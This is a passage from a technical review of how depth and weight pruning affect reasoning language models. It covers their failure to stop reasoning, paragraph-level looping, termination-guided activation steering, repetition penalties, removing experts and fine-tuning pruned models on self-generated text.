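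In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) studied recurrent networks, which work differently from transformers. The networks had learned to repeat a sequence a given number of times and then stop. When Dräger changed their internal count directly, they stopped one copy early and still wrote the shortened sequence correctly in 94.4 per cent of new cases. A comparable test of the late-block hypothesis would give a pruned transformer a finished answer and measure the end token's lead over competing tokens as late blocks are deleted one at a time. If the hypothesis is right, that lead should shrink more than the leads of other correct tokens.

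## Whether pruned reasoning models still recognise the stopping point

A reasoning model has to end its reasoning with an end-of-thinking token before it can answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruned models still recognise where that token belongs. They set individual weights to zero and removed no blocks, so their results apply to depth pruning only by analogy.

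The experiments covered six reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: three Qwen models and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, and two models called OpenThinker3. Pruning set 10 to 70 per cent of the weights in the blocks' matrices to zero, a share known as the sparsity. The main experiments used SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. The test problems were 262 of the harder questions in MATH-500, the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, and 95 easy or medium programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The models wrote four responses to each problem, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off at 16,384 tokens. A response counted as correct only if it committed to a final answer.

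### Unfinished reasoning and wrong answers

To separate a failure to reason from a failure to stop, Nguyen and colleagues looked only at problems that the intact model had solved. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave these results:

| Weights set to zero | MATH-500: correct | Unfinished | Finished but wrong | LiveCodeBench: correct | Unfinished | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
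| 10% | 93% | 1% | 5% | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 92% | 4% | 4% | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| 60% | 78% | 17% | 5% | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| 70% | 26% | 67% | 7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In mathematics, the share of responses that failed to stop rose from 3.8 to 16.8 per cent as sparsity increased from 50 to 60 per cent, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 per cent. That second share was about the same at 10 per cent sparsity, so most of these wrong answers may reflect variation between sampled responses.

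The programming results fit this account less well. Wrong programs were already much more common at 50 per cent sparsity, and at 60 per cent only 48 per cent of the finished programs were correct. Pruning inside the blocks can also produce wrong answers even when the model almost always stops. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* reports a test on 14 problems that the intact model had answered consistently. After 30 per cent feed-forward pruning, only 2 per cent of the outputs reached the token cap, but at least 68 per cent finished with a wrong answer.

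Raising the token limit turned few unfinished outputs into correct answers. On AIME, the 7B Qwen model at 60 per cent sparsity left 68 of its 120 outputs unfinished. When Nguyen and colleagues let these continue to 65,536 tokens, ten ended, but none was correct. At 70 per cent sparsity, none of the 97 unfinished outputs ended. At 50 per cent, 36 of the 51 unfinished outputs ended, but only two were correct.

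The intact model's results help explain this. It left 24 outputs unfinished at the lower cap. At the higher cap, 20 of these finished, all with wrong answers. Some of the unfinished AIME outputs were therefore probably for problems the model could not solve anyway, so ending them sooner would not have helped.

On MATH-500, by contrast, many unfinished outputs already contained the right answer. At 60 per cent sparsity, 41.4 per cent of the 7B Qwen model's unfinished outputs did, as did 39.2 per cent of the 14B model's. In the 7B model's outputs, the answer typically appeared after about 2,100 tokens, 13 per cent of the way through. To identify these outputs, Nguyen and colleagues searched for boxed answers and for sentences with a phrase such as "thus" or "we get" followed by the right value. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used as an independent judge, agreed with this rule on 96 per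 cent of 250 outputs.

Intact reasoning models also continue long after they have found an answer. In five such models, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41 to 52 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. The pruned models are abnormal because they wrote about another 14,000 tokens without ending their reasoning.

If the pruned model stopped when it stated an answer, it would recover only part of the lost accuracy. On MATH-500, the intact 7B model scored 85.1 per cent and the version at 60 per cent sparsity scored 70.2. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that counting the answers stated in unfinished outputs as correct would raise the pruned model's score to 75.2 per cent, recovering a third of the loss. This estimate may be too low, because 21.8 per cent of the outputs were unfinished and counting 41.4 per cent of those as correct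 should add about 9 points instead of 5. The calculation may have counted only the most explicit answers. Even a gain of 9 points would leave two-fifths of the loss unexplained.

### The end-of-thinking token under teacher forcing

Nguyen and colleagues then tested recognition directly. They took the intact model's correct, finished reasoning and fed it to the pruned versions token by token. At the position where the intact model had closed its reasoning, they recorded the probability of the end-of-thinking token. On MATH-500, the probabilities were:

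| Weights set to zero | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| 60% | 0.630 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.983 |
| 70% | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.578 |

The 7B Qwen model had similar results on AIME, with 0.957 at 60 per cent sparsity and 0.036 at 70 per cent. The end-of-thinking token was typically the model's most probable token at the correct stopping point up to 60 per cent sparsity, but typically ranked about seventh or eighth at 70 per cent.

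A model could score well on this test by giving the token a high probability everywhere, so Nguyen and colleagues also measured the token's probability more than 50 tokens before the stopping point. At 60 per cent sparsity, the 7B model gave the token a geometric mean probability of about one in 550 billion at these earlier positions. Even at 70 per cent sparsity, the token remained far more probable at the stopping point than earlier in the text, so the pruned model could still locate the stopping point, although it gave other tokens higher probabilities there.

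A weaker signal at the stopping point cannot by itself explain the unfinished outputs at 60 per cent sparsity. The 7B model has a 0.924 probability of stopping at a clear stopping point, so it would miss about 7.6 per cent of the time, and less often when sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Even if every miss led to endless text, misses would explain less than half of the 16.8 per cent of outputs that did not finish.

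OpenThinker3-7B is the clearest example of a pruned model that recognises the stopping point but fails to stop. At 70 per cent sparsity, it still typically ranked the end-of-thinking token first at the right place. But when it wrote its own reasoning, it failed to finish on 99 per cent of the MATH-500 problems that the intact model had solved.

However, the test makes recognition easy, because the pruned model receives a complete and correct argument, including any concluding sentences the intact model wrote just before it stopped. High scores show that the pruned model recognises the end of such an argument, but are weaker evidence that it would recognise the end of its own, messier reasoning. Siam and colleagues' width-pruned models often failed to stop after complete answers of their own.

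### Repeating a paragraph or moving on

If a model can recognise a stopping point but rarely stops, the problem may be in the text it writes before reaching one. Nguyen and colleagues divided the reasoning into paragraphs and labelled each one cyclic if it largely repeated an earlier paragraph, and progressive otherwise. They divided the number of eight-word sequences that appear in both paragraphs by the number that appear in either, and counted the later paragraph as cyclic if the result was at least 0.5. For example, two paragraphs with ten such sequences each must share at least seven for the later one to be cyclic, since sharing seven gives 7/13, or 0.54, while sharing six gives 6/14, or 0.43.

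They first measured which kind of paragraph a model prefers. They looked for places in the intact model's reasoning where a paragraph opened with a cue such as "wait", "hmm" or "let me check". At each one, they compared two continuations under teacher forcing: a copy of the preceding paragraph, and the new paragraph that the intact model had actually written. The score is the difference between their log-probabilities over the first 32 tokens:

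$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{32}\left[\ln p(x_t^{\text{cyclic}})-\ln p(x_t^{\text{progressive}})\right]$$

The score is the natural log of the repetition's probability divided by the new paragraph's, each given the preceding text, so a negative score means that the new paragraph is more probable. On AIME, the 7B Qwen model averaged −15.3 when intact, −11.9 at 50 per cent sparsity, −9.6 at 60 per cent and −5.0 at 70 per cent. At these averages, the new paragraph was about 4.4 million times as probable as the repetition in the intact model, and about 150 times as probable at 70 per cent sparsity. Pruning made repetition much more likely relative to the new paragraph, but repetition became the more probable of the two on average only in the 1.5B model, at 70 per cent sparsity.

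Part of this shift may reflect generally weaker prediction. The intact model wrote the new paragraph, so any damage is likely to lower that paragraph's probability, whereas copying the previous paragraph requires little understanding. Nguyen and colleagues found that the 7B model's entropy at these places barely changed, which is evidence against a simple increase in uncertainty. They also found a similar shift at randomly chosen paragraphs, so pruned models become more likely to repeat themselves everywhere, not only after a word like "wait".

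In the second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned models the intact model's reasoning up to the first suitable paragraph break after it had stated the right answer, and then sampled continuations. On MATH-500, the pruned 7B model failed to close its reasoning in 56 of 2,560 continuations at 50 per cent sparsity, 388 (15 per cent) at 60 per cent sparsity and 1,667 at 70 per cent sparsity. Failure to find the answer cannot explain these cases, because the supplied reasoning already contained it.

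The pruned model was more likely to enter loops and to stay in them, measured in paragraphs instead of tokens. In the AIME continuations at 60 per cent sparsity, 6.4 per cent of progressive paragraphs were followed by a cyclic one, compared with 2.6 per cent in the intact model. After a cyclic paragraph, the chance of another was 32.7 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent in the intact model. The 2.9 per cent figure is uncertain because the intact model wrote few paragraphs before it stopped. On MATH-500, the intact model's corresponding figure was 15.7 per cent, and pruning only about doubled it.

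These results suggest that a moderately pruned model still recognises the end of a finished argument, and that it fails to stop mainly because it does not finish its own. Its text keeps returning to earlier steps instead. Near-verbatim repetition explains only part of the surplus text. The AIME transition rates at 60 per cent sparsity imply that about 9 per cent of paragraphs were cyclic, in runs averaging 1.5 paragraphs. Much of the surplus must therefore have been rephrased repetition, loops within a single long paragraph, or new but fruitless reasoning, none of which this measure counts as cyclic.

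### Steering towards termination

Nguyen and colleagues next tried to make pruned models stop by changing the residual stream during generation, without changing any weights. Their method, termination-guided activation steering, uses the same kind of branch point as the second experiment, taken from a separate collection of mathematics problems. A pruned model samples several continuations from each branch point $b$. Some finish the reasoning, and others reach the length limit.

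For each group, the method averages the residual stream vectors after a given block. The average runs only from the branch point to the place where the intact model stopped, which keeps the long looping tail out of it. If $\mu_b^{+}$ is the average for the continuations that ended and $\mu_b^{-}$ the average for those that did not, the termination direction over all branch points $B$ is

$$r=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\left(\mu_b^{+}-\mu_b^{-}\right)$$

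Suppose the vectors have two components. At one branch point, the averages are (3, 1) for the continuations that ended and (1, 2) for the others, a difference of (2, −1). At another, they are (5, 4) and (3, 3), a difference of (2, 1). The mean difference is (2, 0). Both continuations at a branch point are about the same problem, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to that problem.

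The researchers calculate a direction for every block and keep the one that best separates ended from unfinished continuations on branch points held back for this purpose. In the 7B Qwen model this was block 20. At every token, they then add a multiple of that direction to the stream vector $h_t$:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the stream vectors at that block, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For the 7B model at 60 per cent sparsity, $\alpha$ was 1.25, so the added vector was longer than the average stream vector.

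Each model needs only one direction. For the 7B model, directions from versions at 50, 60 and 70 per cent sparsity had cosine similarities of at least 0.87. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the labels "ended" and "unfinished" in one version, the average similarity fell to about 0.4. They chose the strength separately for each sparsity level.

For the 7B model at 60 per cent sparsity, the results were:

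| Test | Measure | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Correct | 85.1% | 70.2% | 73.7% |
| MATH-500 | Finished | 98.3% | 78.2% | 88.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Correct | 42.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Finished | 80.0% | 43.3% | 54.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Correct | 59.2% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Finished | 83.7% | 34.2% | 50.5% |

Steering got many more outputs to finish, but it improved accuracy much less. Across all six models at 60 per cent sparsity, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points, and outputs became 12.3 per cent shorter, or 1,423 tokens each. The 7B model also reconsidered less often, as the number of paragraphs opening with a reconsideration cue fell from 12.3 to 5.8 per 1,000 tokens.

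To check that steering does more than give a model a second try, Nguyen and colleagues reran the unsteered models with a different random seed. On MATH-500 at 60 per cent sparsity, steering turned 26 to 44 per cent of the three Qwen models' unfinished outputs into correct answers, compared with 17 per cent for the rerun. Of the outputs that had finished with a wrong answer, steering corrected 31 per cent and the rerun 32 per cent. This is good evidence that steering helps the models stop but does not improve their reasoning.

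Steering also has drawbacks. At 60 per cent sparsity, 11 per cent of the 7B model's correct MATH-500 answers became wrong or unfinished under steering, though a rerun would also lose some. Raising the steering strength to 2 increased the share of finished LiveCodeBench outputs to 57.9 per cent, but only 16.3 per cent were correct. When the direction was reversed at the same strength, only 1.8 per cent finished, which shows that steering along this direction strongly affects whether the model stops.

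Simpler interventions sometimes worked as well as steering or better. One ends the reasoning after 8,192 tokens and prompts the model for its answer. With 60 per cent of its weights zeroed, the 7B model scored 75.0 per cent on MATH-500 with this method and 73.7 per cent with steering. With 70 per cent zeroed, it scored 43.3 and 39.7 per cent respectively. But a fixed limit also cuts off useful reasoning, and it lowered the intact 14B model's LiveCodeBench score from 73.2 to 63.4 per cent. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), which studies models stored at lower numerical precision, lowers the logits of 50 hesitation words. This shortened a 1.5B Qwen model's reasoning by 12 to 23 per cent while preserving accuracy.

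At 60 per cent sparsity, LoRA training of the remaining weights raised the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score from 14.7 to 33.4 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for steering. The training data were correct solutions by the intact 14B model, so the 7B model may have learned something new as well as recovering lost ability. Still, the difference between the two methods suggests that much of the damage to programming was not a failure to stop.

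### What may carry over to removing blocks

Pruned reasoning models probably still tend to return to earlier steps. Wang and colleagues removed one block, chosen by Block Influence, from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. The share of outputs with a verbatim loop rose from 30 to 83 per cent. Their samples include this kind of reconsideration, with one output repeating "But wait, let me check again" while going over cases it had already examined.

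In that sample, however, the model kept going without having reached the correct answer. The problem asks for how many whole numbers $k$ from −500 to 500 the equation $\log(kx)=2\log(x+2)$ has exactly one real solution. The pruned model found $k=8$ and then kept returning to the negative values. It was right to recheck them, because all 500 also qualify and the correct answer is 501. But it never settled whether they counted, so it failed at reasoning as well as at stopping.

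Penalising repetition does little good in models pruned by block or by weight, since correct reasoning and working code both need some repetition. Wang and colleagues removed one block from Qwen3-8B by each of three methods. When they raised the penalty on tokens already used from zero to its highest setting, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 47.8 to 12.2 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues prevented weight-pruned models from repeating any 32-token sequence, which lowered the 14B model's LiveCodeBench score at 50 per cent sparsity from 62.4 to 46.6 per cent.

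Steering a model against reconsideration after block removal might also suppress some of the few useful checks it still makes. Not counting unproductive loops, Wang and colleagues found that s1.1-7B verified its work 0.9 times per AIME problem with one block removed, compared with 2.2 times when intact.

The finding that reasoning largely survives is less likely to carry over to block removal, except perhaps for very small cuts. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, compared depth and width pruning at the same model size and without retraining. The intact Qwen3-14B solved 72.2 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems. Removing seven of its 40 blocks, chosen by Block Influence, reduced the score to zero, while removing the same number of parameters from inside the feed-forward layers reduced it to 64.4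 per cent.

Some depth-pruned models also fail to stop even when they are not looping. Lim and colleagues reduced Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, by the equivalent of nine of its 40 blocks and tested it on graduate-level science questions. When they used the merging method LaCo, every output reached the cap of about 32,000 tokens, but their detector found no sustained repetition. The outputs were incoherent fragments. Zhang and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B after heavy pruning. Stopping earlier would not help, because such text contains no finished argument.

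Researchers could test whether depth-pruned models still recognise the stopping point by repeating Nguyen and colleagues' teacher-forcing test after removing each successive block. They would compare how much probability the end-of-thinking token loses with how much other tokens lose. If the end-of-thinking token kept a high probability, they could then let each version continue from just after the right answer and count how many outputs end. Many unfinished outputs would then mean that depth-pruned models fail in the same way as Nguyen and colleagues' weight-pruned ones.

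## Competition mathematics after up to 60 per cent of blocks are removed

In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) removed up to 60 per cent of a model's blocks without recovery training. For each version, they counted how many outputs stopped on their own and how many were correct.

### Choosing the blocks and counting the outputs

Three of the seven models tested are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their experts for each token. One of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, stores about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. The other four are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

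They chose the blocks with an adapted version of SLEB, the step-by-step search by Song and colleagues, measuring perplexity on samples from a collection of 2,048 examples in seven fields, including mathematics and code. They had assembled this collection for *RAZOR* (2026), their method for removing experts.

Some newer models combine different kinds of block. A copy of Qwen3.6's model card, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*, lists ten groups of four blocks, each with three blocks that use a form of attention needing less computation, followed by one with ordinary attention. Song and Zheng matched their cuts to such patterns. The number of blocks removed rises in steps of four for Qwen3.6, up to 24 of 40, and in steps of six for Gemma-4-26B. They removed between two and 24 of GLM-4.7-Flash's 47 blocks.

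Each version generated 2,048 outputs for each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME competition, or 61,440 in total. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The software sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and limited each output to 8,192 tokens, including the reasoning and the final answer. An output counts as finished if the model ended it before the limit. The grader also scores unfinished outputs, so one that already states the right answer can count as correct.

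### Stopping returns, but correct answers do not

The results for the intact models and the larger cuts were:

| Model and blocks removed | Finished, correct | Finished, wrong | Hit the cap, correct | Hit the cap, wrong | Share that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, none | 42,778 | 6,322 | 9 | 12,331 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.6, 30% | 223 | 4,153 | 3 | 57,061 | 92.9% |
| Qwen3.6, 40% | 7 | 10,098 | 0 | 51,335 | 83.6% |
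| Qwen3.6, 50% | 2 | 27,939 | 0 | 33,499 | 54.5% |
| GLM-4.7, none | 19,983 | 38,794 | 4 | 2,659 | 4.3% |
| GLM-4.7, 25% | 0 | 578 | 1 | 60,861 | 99.1% |
| GLM-4.7, 38% | 0 | 4 | 0 | 61,436 | 99.99% |
| GLM-4.7, 50% | 0 | 3,287 | 1 | 58,152 | 94.6% |

The intact Qwen3.6 finished four-fifths of its outputs, and 87 per cent of those were correct. With 30 per cent of its blocks removed, it rarely stopped, and its 226 correct outputs all belonged to three problems. With half its blocks removed, it finished 45 per cent of its outputs, but only two of those 27,941 were correct. Random guesses from 0 to 999 would have produced about 28 correct answers, so the model must have given no usable answer in most of these outputs or repeated the same few wrong ones.

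If a badly damaged model gives the end token a probability of one in 13,500 at every step, regardless of the text, about 45 per cent of its outputs will end before the 8,192-token cap. Qwen3.6 may have started stopping again through this kind of accident, or because it writes something that looks like an ending to a worthless solution. Song and Zheng did not measure the end token's probability, so distinguishing these explanations would require a teacher-forced test like the one Nguyen and colleagues ran on weight-pruned models.

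The intact GLM almost always stopped, although two-thirds of its finished answers were wrong. With a quarter of its blocks removed, 99 per cent of its outputs hit the cap, and at the next cut in the table only four outputs finished. More outputs finished at 50 per cent removal, but all of them were wrong. The failure to stop peaked at a deeper cut in GLM than in Qwen3.6, where the share of outputs hitting the cap was already falling by 40 per cent removal.

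Song and Zheng caution that these counts cannot show whether forcing the models to stop earlier would produce more correct answers. There is little sign that it would when more blocks are removed, since almost none of the outputs that reached the length cap contained the right answer.

### Average length hides the failures

The average length of Qwen3.6's outputs rose from 4,923 tokens to 7,806 when it lost 30 per cent of its blocks, then fell to 1,564 at 60 per cent removal. The model solved none of the problems at 60 per cent removal, so its shorter outputs there don't indicate greater efficiency.

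At 60 per cent removal, at most 19 per cent of the outputs can have reached the cap, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 1,564. At least four in five therefore stopped on their own, with a wrong answer or no answer.

Leaving out the unfinished outputs does not solve the problem, because the average then ignores runaway outputs. These were the most common kind when Qwen3.5-4B, a dense model, lost half its blocks. Its average output length was close to the cap, but the outputs that finished were much shorter. The pruned model solved no AIME problems.

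A more useful measure is the number of tokens generated per correct answer, which is the average length divided by the share of correct outputs. It is about 7,100 for the intact Qwen3.6 and 2.1 million with 30 per cent of the blocks removed. With 60 per cent removed, it has no finite value because no outputs are correct.

### Doubling the token cap

A cap of 8,192 tokens might cut off good solutions, so Song and Zheng repeated some of the tests on Qwen3.6 with a cap of 16,384:

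| Blocks removed | Correct, 8,192 cap | Correct, 16,384 cap | Hit the 8,192 cap | Hit the 16,384 cap | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 75.9% | 20.1% | 0.1% | 29, then 29 |
| 4 of 40 | 48.1% | 49.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 28, then 28 |
| 12 of 40 | 0.37% | 0.37% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 3, then 5 |

With the higher cap, the intact model finished nearly all its outputs and gained six points of accuracy. The version with four blocks removed also finished nearly all of its outputs but gained only 1.4 points, so most of the additional outputs it finished must have been wrong.

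With 12 blocks removed, the higher cap made almost no difference to stopping. If outputs still running at 8,192 tokens had been as likely to stop in the second half as outputs were in the first, 86 per cent would have reached the higher cap, but 93 per cent did. An output that has run for 8,192 tokens therefore seems to be stuck, which resembles a loop in which each repetition makes the end token less likely. Average length nearly doubled, to 15,443 tokens, and accuracy stayed the same. The two additional solved problems came from rare successes.

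Programming tests gave a similar result. With 12 blocks removed, about half of the outputs on LiveCodeBench reached either cap, and accuracy stayed at about 7 per cent. Some test conditions differed between the two runs, so small differences between their results mean little.

### Penalties on repetition, and other sampling settings

Song and Zheng tested repetition penalties, which are meant to prevent loops, only on intact models. On AIME, Qwen3.6's accuracy stayed between 69.5 and 70.2 per cent as they raised the penalty from 1.00, which has no effect, to 1.15. GLM's accuracy fell from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent at a penalty of 1.05 and to zero at 1.10, where almost every output ran to the cap.

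Wang and colleagues found that a repetition penalty harmed depth-pruned models. They also tried a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's logit in proportion to how often the token has already appeared. With one block removed from Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 43.3 per cent without the frequency penalty to 15.6 per cent with a penalty of 0.1, the lowest setting they tried.

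Even a frequency penalty of 0.1 subtracts 5 from the logit of an equals sign that has appeared 50 times, which cuts its probability relative to a token that has not appeared by a factor of about 150. Whole phrases also recur in correct solutions. Song and Zheng found that some eight-word sequence occurred at least three times in 65 per cent of GLM's correct, finished AIME solutions when the model was intact, and in 89 per cent when nine of its 47 blocks were removed.

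A moderate temperature helped more. Averaged over three pruning methods, Qwen3-8B with one block removed solved 36.3 per cent of the AIME problems with greedy decoding and 48.2 per cent at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 2, it solved almost none. With two blocks removed, no temperature raised accuracy above 15 per cent.

### More reasoning after one to three removals

Test-time scaling means spending more computation on each answer, either by letting a model reason for longer or by sampling more answers. Wang and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, giving the models between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning. They reduced the number of blocks in three ways: removing blocks by Block Influence, removing the deepest blocks except the last, and merging blocks with LaCo.

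With one block removed, Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer reasoning. Its average accuracy on AIME rose from 35.2 per cent with 512 reasoning tokens to 44.8 per cent with 8,192. With two removed, it rose only from 7.8 to 14.8 per cent. After the smaller s1.1-7B lost two blocks, longer reasoning either failed to improve its scores or lowered them. Additional samples did not close the gap either. Wang and colleagues removed blocks one at a time and found that almost every block mattered for long reasoning.

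These small cuts did much more harm than removing four of Qwen3.6's 40 blocks, after which it still solved 48 per cent of the AIME problems. The models, problems and ways of choosing blocks all differ, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap. Choosing blocks by their effect on perplexity, measured partly on mathematics and code, may have helped Qwen3.6.

Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the block removals on the same two models and also found large losses. Setting 10 or 20 per cent of individual weights to zero mostly left accuracy about the same, and sometimes raised it. The apparent gains are uncertain, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and each result averages only three runs. But block removal consistently reduced accuracy more than zeroing weights did across four tests,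 even though removing one or two blocks takes away only 3 to 7 per cent of the parameters.

### Which two of GLM's 47 blocks

The choice of blocks can matter even when few are removed. Song and Zheng removed two blocks from GLM, 4 per cent of its depth, and compared two ways of choosing them. When they cut from the deep end and kept the final block, the model solved three of the 30 AIME problems (10 per cent) at least once in 2,048 attempts. When they used the perplexity-based search, it solved 27 (90 per cent).

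This fits the finding of Gromov and colleagues that cutting from the deep end works badly until further training repairs the gap.

The sample texts can also affect which blocks are chosen. For Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that Block Influence picked block 20 first when they measured it on books, but block 2 when they used mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, it picked block 25 first in both cases.

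### Removing experts or feed-forward width instead

Song and Zheng compared block removal with two other ways of pruning the same models: removing experts, and narrowing every feed-forward network. They measured coverage, which is pass@k over all the attempts, as a percentage of the intact model's. The figures below average this over two mathematics and two programming tests, with half of each kind of unit removed. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token:

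| Half removed | Qwen3.6: total | Qwen3.6: active | Qwen3.6: coverage kept | GLM: total | GLM: active | GLM: coverage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 34.7bn | 2.95bn | 100% | 29.9bn | 3.58bn | 100% |
| Experts | 18.5bn | 2.94bn | 100.6% | 16.1bn | 3.58bn | 100.4% |
| Feed-forward width | 18.5bn | 2.38bn | 48.4% | 15.8bn | 2.46bn | 18.8% |
| Blocks | 17.8bn | 1.73bn | 9.4% | 14.7bn | 1.92bn | 5.4% |

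Halving the number of blocks removes somewhat more of the total parameters than halving the number of experts, and the difference in active parameters is much larger. A model with half its experts still uses the same number of them for each token, so it does nearly as much computation as before. Removing half the blocks removes over 40 per cent of the active parameters, including the attention parameters in those blocks. Part of the advantage of removing experts therefore comes from keeping more of the computation.

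With smaller cuts to Qwen3.6, whether block removal or width pruning does better depends on whether the models are matched by total or active parameters. Removing 12 blocks and removing 30 per cent of the feed-forward width each leave about 25 billion parameters in total, but AIME accuracy is 0.4 per cent after the block removal and 22 per cent after the width pruning. Removing only four blocks gives 48 per cent accuracy with about as many active parameters as the width-pruned model (2.7 against 2.6 billion), though with 6 billion more parameters in total.

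Coverage after thousands of attempts can include lucky guesses. A program that printed random numbers from 0 to 999 would have an 87 per cent chance of producing the correct answer to any given AIME problem within 2,048 attempts. Song and Zheng found one lucky success in a version of Qwen3.6 with a quarter of its experts removed. Its only accepted answer to one problem, 393, came from a derivation in which errors of +243 and −243 cancelled out. However, removing half the experts preserved much of the models' single-attempt accuracy as well as their coverage. Accuracy stayed at 93 per cent of the original in Qwen3.6 and 76 per cent in GLM.

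Even removing experts made stopping less reliable. In *RAZOR*, removing half of Qwen3.6's experts raised the share of LiveCodeBench outputs that reached the 8,192-token cap from 16.0 to 25.8 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of those outputs were highly repetitive, so repetition explains very little of the increase.

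## Fine-tuning a pruned model on fixed text

Song and Zheng tested their pruned models without further training, but most people who remove blocks train the model afterwards to recover some of the lost quality. The simplest way is to train it to predict fixed text, meaning text that exists before training starts, token by token. Gromov and colleagues trained their pruned models this way on ordinary web text. Later studies use prompts with answers, and their results depend heavily on who wrote the answers.

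### Learning from tokens or from probabilities

Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of training a pruned model on fixed answers. The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses the answers that came with the data, which were written by people or other models. The second uses the intact model's answers to the same prompts. The third, distillation, trains the pruned model to match the intact model's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a fixed answer, instead of only to predict the token that comes next.

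Let $y_t$ be the token at position $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens. If the pruned model gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ and the intact model gives it $q_t(v)$, the losses for training on text and for distillation are

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t(y_t),\qquad L_{\text{distil}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v q_t(v)\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

At each position, the gradient of the text loss with respect to a token's logit is $p_t(v)-1$ for the token in the text and $p_t(v)$ for every other token. For the distillation loss, the gradient is $p_t(v)-q_t(v)$. Training raises a logit when its gradient is negative and lowers it when positive.

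This difference affects whether the pruned model learns to stop. Suppose an answer could reasonably end after a certain sentence. At that point, the intact model gives the end token a probability of 70 per cent and the word "Therefore" 25 per cent, while the pruned model gives them 40 and 45 per cent. If the fixed answer continues with "Therefore", the gradient of the text loss with respect to the end token's logit is 0.40, so training makes stopping less likely. Distillation makes stopping more likely because its gradient is −0.30.

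Fine-tuning on fixed text can still teach the pruned model the right probabilities on average if the intact model sampled the answers. For example, if the intact model gives a 70 per cent probability of ending an answer at some point, about 70 per cent of its sampled answers that reach that point will end there. If someone else wrote the answers, the pruned model will learn that writer's habits instead. Distillation gives a more precise target, but it also requires running the intact model on all the training text or storing its probabilities.

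### Why the intact model's own answers are easier to learn

Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, tested how much it matters who writes the fine-tuning text. They removed runs of two to ten blocks, chosen by angular distance, from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the intact model each training problem with its original solution and had it rewrite the solution in its own words. If the rewrite reached a different final answer, they kept the original.

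The training data were 50,000 problems from OpenMathInstruct, whose original solutions come from another model, Mixtral-8x7B, and combine English with Python code. Thangarasa and colleagues trained the pruned models with rank-8 LoRA. The intact model solved 75.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems, and the pruned versions scored as follows:

| Blocks removed | No training | Original solutions | Rewritten solutions |
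|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 32 | 67.4% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| 4 of 32 | 56.2% | 44.4% | 69.4% |
| 6 of 32 | 1.3% | 43.8% | 66.6% |
| 8 of 32 | 0% | 29.6% | 57.7% |
| 10 of 32 | 0% | 15.4% | 44.6% |

With two blocks removed, training on the original solutions lowered accuracy by 22 points. Pruning cannot explain this drop, because the model had already lost the same blocks before this training. One possible cause is that the model learned from the solutions to leave its calculations to Python. The test probably did not run the code, so the model would have had to guess the results.

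A more general explanation comes from the loss. If answers come from a source with distribution $S$ and the pruned model has distribution $P$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_S[-\ln P]=H(S)+D(S\,\|\,P)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of the source, which training cannot reduce, and $D$ is the KL divergence. When the intact model writes the answers, $D$ measures only the damage from pruning. When another writer produces them, $D$ also includes every difference in wording, layout and method between that writer and the intact model, and training has to remove those differences too.

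For example, suppose the intact model begins a calculation in words 95 per cent of the time and in Python 5 per cent of the time, and pruning changes this to 90 and 10 per cent. If every training solution uses Python, the pruned model's loss at this point is 2.3, compared with an average of 0.22 on the intact model's own solutions. Training on the Python solutions would therefore change how the pruned model begins calculations, which pruning had hardly damaged.

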